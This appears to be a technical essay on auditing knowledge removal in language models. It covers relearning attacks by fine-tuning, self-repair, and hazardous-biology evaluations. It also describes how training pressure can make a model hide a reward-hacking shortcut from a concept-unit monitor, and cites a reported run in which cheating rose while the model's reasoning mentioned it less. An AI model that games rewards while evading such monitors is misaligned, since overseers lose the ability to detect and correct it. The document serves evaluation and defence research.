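An attack meant to recover hidden knowledge needs to be tested on a model known to contain some. Deeb and Roger built such a model by teaching it birthdays with the later half of its layers frozen, then training it to unlearn them with the earlier half frozen. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, though the weights trained on them were unchanged. Fine-tuning on T raised accuracy to 83%. If an attack can't recover the birthdays from this model, its failure on another model is no evidence that the knowledge was removed.

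Poorly chosen settings can cause this kind of failure. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, one standard optimiser recovered nothing from any model, and another ruined every model's general performance. Deeb and Roger also tested RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After searching widely over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy from the RepNoise model as they got by fine-tuning the original.

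### How much fine-tuning to try

Testing after a single amount of further training can miss a failure that appears with more. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a model that its developers had hardened against relearning. After training on ten examples of the unwanted behaviour, the model showed it on 2.2% of held-out items in one run and 3.3% in another. After 25 examples, it did so on 88.3%.

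*Deep Ignorance* ran the largest test here. It trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from hazardous biology papers. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked some of these documents during the last phase of training and kept those it labeled harmless. The researchers then fine-tuned the finished models on 24,453 documents about hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps, or 300 million tokens.

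The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best earlier safeguards, with no visible loss of unrelated ability. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, is a form of post-training that scrambles the model's hidden state when it processes a dangerous subject.

That budget is about 600 times the half a million tokens that Roland and colleagues used for GRAM. GRAM matched filtering on the smaller budget, but that doesn't show it would on the larger one. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers don't consider even 300 million tokens a large amount, because someone equipped to run 100 steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than compute, noting that WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. Their attack went through the same documents twice, so it used only about 150 million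 tokens of distinct text. An auditor should therefore report the number of different documents as well as the number of tokens.

Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for filtering whole documents than *Deep Ignorance* did. They fine-tuned models with 1.8 billion weights on medical text until these matched an unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU, and a model trained with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many. The gap between filtering and RMU widened as models grew. *Deep Ignorance* tested a different subject and stopped at a different point, so the two papers' ratios aren't directly comparable. But resistance evidently varies widely with the kind of filtering, so an auditor has to say which kind the comparison model had.

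### Reading a relearning curve

In this invented example, an auditor tests a virology module on 1,000 new four-option questions. The full model scores 70%. The table gives the best score at each fine-tuning budget.

| Virology tokens | Module deleted | Never trained on virology | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 31% | 28% |
| 0.5 million | 34% | 34% | 55% |
| 5 million | 45% | 41% | 66% |
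| 50 million | 60% | 52% | 70% |

The unlearned model looks safest before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on half a million tokens, its score rises by 27 points, while the score of the model that never trained on virology rises by three. Most of the unlearned model's gain must therefore be old knowledge coming back.

The model without its module passes after half a million tokens of further training. After five million, it scores four points higher than the never-trained model, but with 1,000 questions the margin of error on that difference is also about four points, so the auditor can't yet tell whether anything was hidden. After 50 million, the gap is eight points, well outside the margin. Taking out the module removed most of the virology knowledge, but the remaining weights still make the subject easier to relearn.

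Whether this is acceptable depends on the access stated at the start. It may be acceptable for a provider that never lets customers fine-tune. If the weights are to be public, the relevant figure is the 60%, because it makes no difference to an attacker how much of it is old knowledge.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* summarises such curves with a *kept share*, the part of the original reduction that survives fine-tuning:

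(original score − score after fine-tuning) / (original score − score before fine-tuning)

At 50 million tokens, the model without its module keeps (70 − 60)/(70 − 30) = 25% of the reduction, and the never-trained model keeps 46%. This measure can give a high kept share to a method that removed little in the first place. In the paper's results, an unlearning method called NPO reduced Qwen3.5's biosecurity score only from 83.2% to 76.4%. After fine-tuning, the score was 76.0%, so NPO's kept share is 106%. The paper avoids this problem by comparing REX's kept share only with those of the methods that had removed the most.

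*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) handles unequal starting points differently, by comparing copies of models that had nearly the same score before the attack. The researchers saved each model repeatedly during unlearning and attacked every saved copy. A developer could make the same comparison with gates or multipliers by choosing settings that give equal scores beforehand.

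### Fresh questions and neighbouring skills

Test questions have to stay out of both the search for settings, as Vanagas and colleagues' results showed, and the relearning data. Simply splitting the questions into two sets isn't enough to keep them out of the relearning data, because different questions can depend on the same information. Deeb and Roger found that some WMDP questions overlap in this way, so they removed the overlaps before splitting the set. Their method works best for separate facts, because it is hard to find training examples for a skill such as programming that don't also teach what is on the test.

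The format of the test also matters. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, criticises the assumption that answers to a held-out set of questions are enough to show what knowledge remains. In *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers removed multiple-choice questions that a model could answer by spotting patterns in the options. They also used a version that tested how plausible the model found each answer as a continuation, without showing it the options together. They then searched for changes to the hidden state that would draw out correct answers, which worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version but not on the other. They suspect that the changes improved the model's test-taking rather than its knowledge of biology.

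The same test should also measure neighbouring skills, because a broken model can look secure. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1. Two versions that still worked properly, both treated with forms of RMU, regained 27 and 30 percentage points on hazardous questions. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little because they could no longer answer most questions of any kind.

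An auditor can set a minimum for a model's general usefulness before testing for relearning. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* excluded any method that at least halved a model's score on any of four general tests. Average scores can still hide damage to knowledge closely related to the removed subject. On Gemma 4, the biology and health score was 59.8% after REX and 60.4% after RMU, so neither method removed hazardous biology while sparing ordinary biology.

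### Repeating the test after post-training

Further training can restore removed knowledge even when it doesn't cover that subject. *Deep Ignorance* reports that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. On Gemma 4, an unlearning method called gradient difference at first reached a lower biosecurity score than REX, 28.6% against 33.6%. After the Shanghai team's instruction fine-tuning, which left out the life sciences, the gradient difference score rose to 77.4%, almost the original model's score, while the REX score rose far less.

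The score before post-training is therefore a poor guide to the score afterwards. The Shanghai team measured its score at 0, 10, 50, 100 and 250 million tokens, and repeated measurements like these would show a developer when a handle begins to fail. Nobody yet knows whether post-training strengthens or weakens GRAM's modules, so a developer who uses them would need similar measurements. These would have to cover the modules on as well as off, because a switch can also fail by losing its effect on an authorised user's model.

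The final test should use the file or service that people will get. For most of its intermediate measurements, the Shanghai team blocked the extra experts instead of deleting them. Where it tried both, the scores agreed to within the statistical error. Comparing the two takes little effort and would catch cases where the software's "off" setting leaves something running.

### When the rest of the network makes up for a missing part

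Models can sometimes compensate for a disabled component without further training, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues switched off one attention layer and found that a later layer partly compensated. Rushing and Nanda found the same when they removed single attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), but the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from prompt to prompt.

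Because of self-repair, a module's normal contribution does not reliably predict the effect of switching it off. If a module adds 3 points to the score for a hazardous answer, and later layers add 2 when it is switched off, the score falls by only 1. Later layers can compensate this way only if they have the necessary information, so the experiment also helps reveal knowledge outside the module.

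A handle's position determines how much the rest of the model can compensate when the handle is used to switch something off. Steerling-8B's concept layer comes after all the ordinary layers, so nothing downstream can compensate when an operator deletes a concept's contribution. GRAM has a module in every layer and switches them all off together, but the shared blocks between them still run and may compensate. In a mixture of experts, the router immediately selects another expert to replace the one switched off. An auditor should therefore measure the model's final answers with the part off, and also test switching off combinations of parts, since one part may compensate for the loss of another.

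### When training pushes on a readable unit

A concept unit is useful for monitoring only while its value tracks the concept. If developers penalise that value during training, the penalty can fall because the model's behaviour changes or because the unit responds less to the concept.

In an invented example, a model uses a shortcut with strength *a*, and a concept unit labelled "shortcut" has the value *k* = *w* × *a*, where *w* is how strongly the unit responds. The task rewards the shortcut, and the developer adds a penalty of twice the unit's value, so the loss is −*a* + 2*wa*. Each update moves *a* and *w* by a tenth of their gradients.

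| Updates | Shortcut *a* | Response *w* | Unit's value *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

At first the penalty shrinks the shortcut. But the unit's response shrinks faster, and once *w* is below 0.5 the penalty is too weak to outweigh the reward. By the fifth update, the unit's value has fallen by 89% and the shortcut by only 13%, and the shortcut is growing again. Freezing *w* at 1 would have kept the shortcut shrinking by 0.1 per update. In a large network, however, the model could learn to represent the shortcut in a form the frozen unit doesn't detect.

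Google has measured something similar in written reasoning. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the training signal acted on what the model wrote while reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of cheats that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Dragan and Popa (2026) introduce Google's approach to safety for Gemini 4 Argon in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

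The 61% probably overstates how many cheats the model stopped mentioning. If cheating rose by 26% and the reasoning still mentioned 63.6% of it, the number of mentioned cheats fell by only about 10%. Much of the drop would then come from the model using such words less often rather than acknowledging fewer cheats.

The same incentive applies to concept units, though the percentages don't. Developers can keep training a concept layer's units on labelled examples, which penalises a unit for failing to activate on text known to contain the concept. Google's run apparently lacked this protection, which covers only the kinds of example that have labels. A layer like Steerling-8B's also offers more places to put the information, because it has over 100,000 unlabelled units and a residual channel. Leakage in jointly trained classifiers shows that even the ordinary task loss can fill concept units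 with unrelated information, and a direct penalty applies stronger pressure.

Developers who want to monitor a unit should therefore keep its value out of the reward. After each round of training, they can compare the unit with fresh labels and with a new probe that was not used in training. If the probe detects the concept in cases where the unit no longer does, the unit has stopped reliably representing the concept it is named after.

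### Knowledge from outside the model

A model can still use hazardous knowledge supplied in the prompt, even if that knowledge was completely removed from the model itself. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from summaries of hazardous biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert alone but trivial with the summary. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking failed even then. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied summaries.

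If a question is trivial for a model that has the summary, it tests little more than reading comprehension. A filtered model may lack the background knowledge it would need to follow a long laboratory procedure, notice an error in it and adapt it to the available equipment. The experiment shows that filtering doesn't stop a model from passing on information it is given, but not that a search tool fully replaces the missing training.

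The same worry applies to models that keep learning while in use, or that reason well enough to work out missing facts. In the discussion of a forum post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, one participant argues that removal is still worthwhile. A provider that runs the model can monitor the text that users or search tools supply and step in before the model gives dangerous instructions. Working out virology from source material also takes more computation than remembering it, since the model might first have to read millions of tokens.

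The first argument relies again on the classifiers that a module was supposed to supplement, and it doesn't help once the weights are public. The second is stronger when the model lacks a whole field than when it lacks a single fact, which an attacker may find on one page with a search. It also weakens as computation gets cheaper. Still, an attacker needs some idea of which documents to look for, and a model that lacks knowledge of the subject is less able to help with that.

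Continual learning is harder to deal with, because every update is another round of training and test results soon go out of date. One possible approach, based on REX, is to keep the removable experts active during updates, so that they learn the hazardous material, and to leave them out when serving the public. It is an open question whether this would work over months of small updates.

An auditor can ask a model with tools the same questions under three conditions: with no outside help, with the relevant text in the prompt, and with the search tools that real users will have. A model that can reason at length should be allowed to do so each time. If deleting the module lowers only the first score, the deletion protects only against someone who has the model but neither the relevant text nor search tools.
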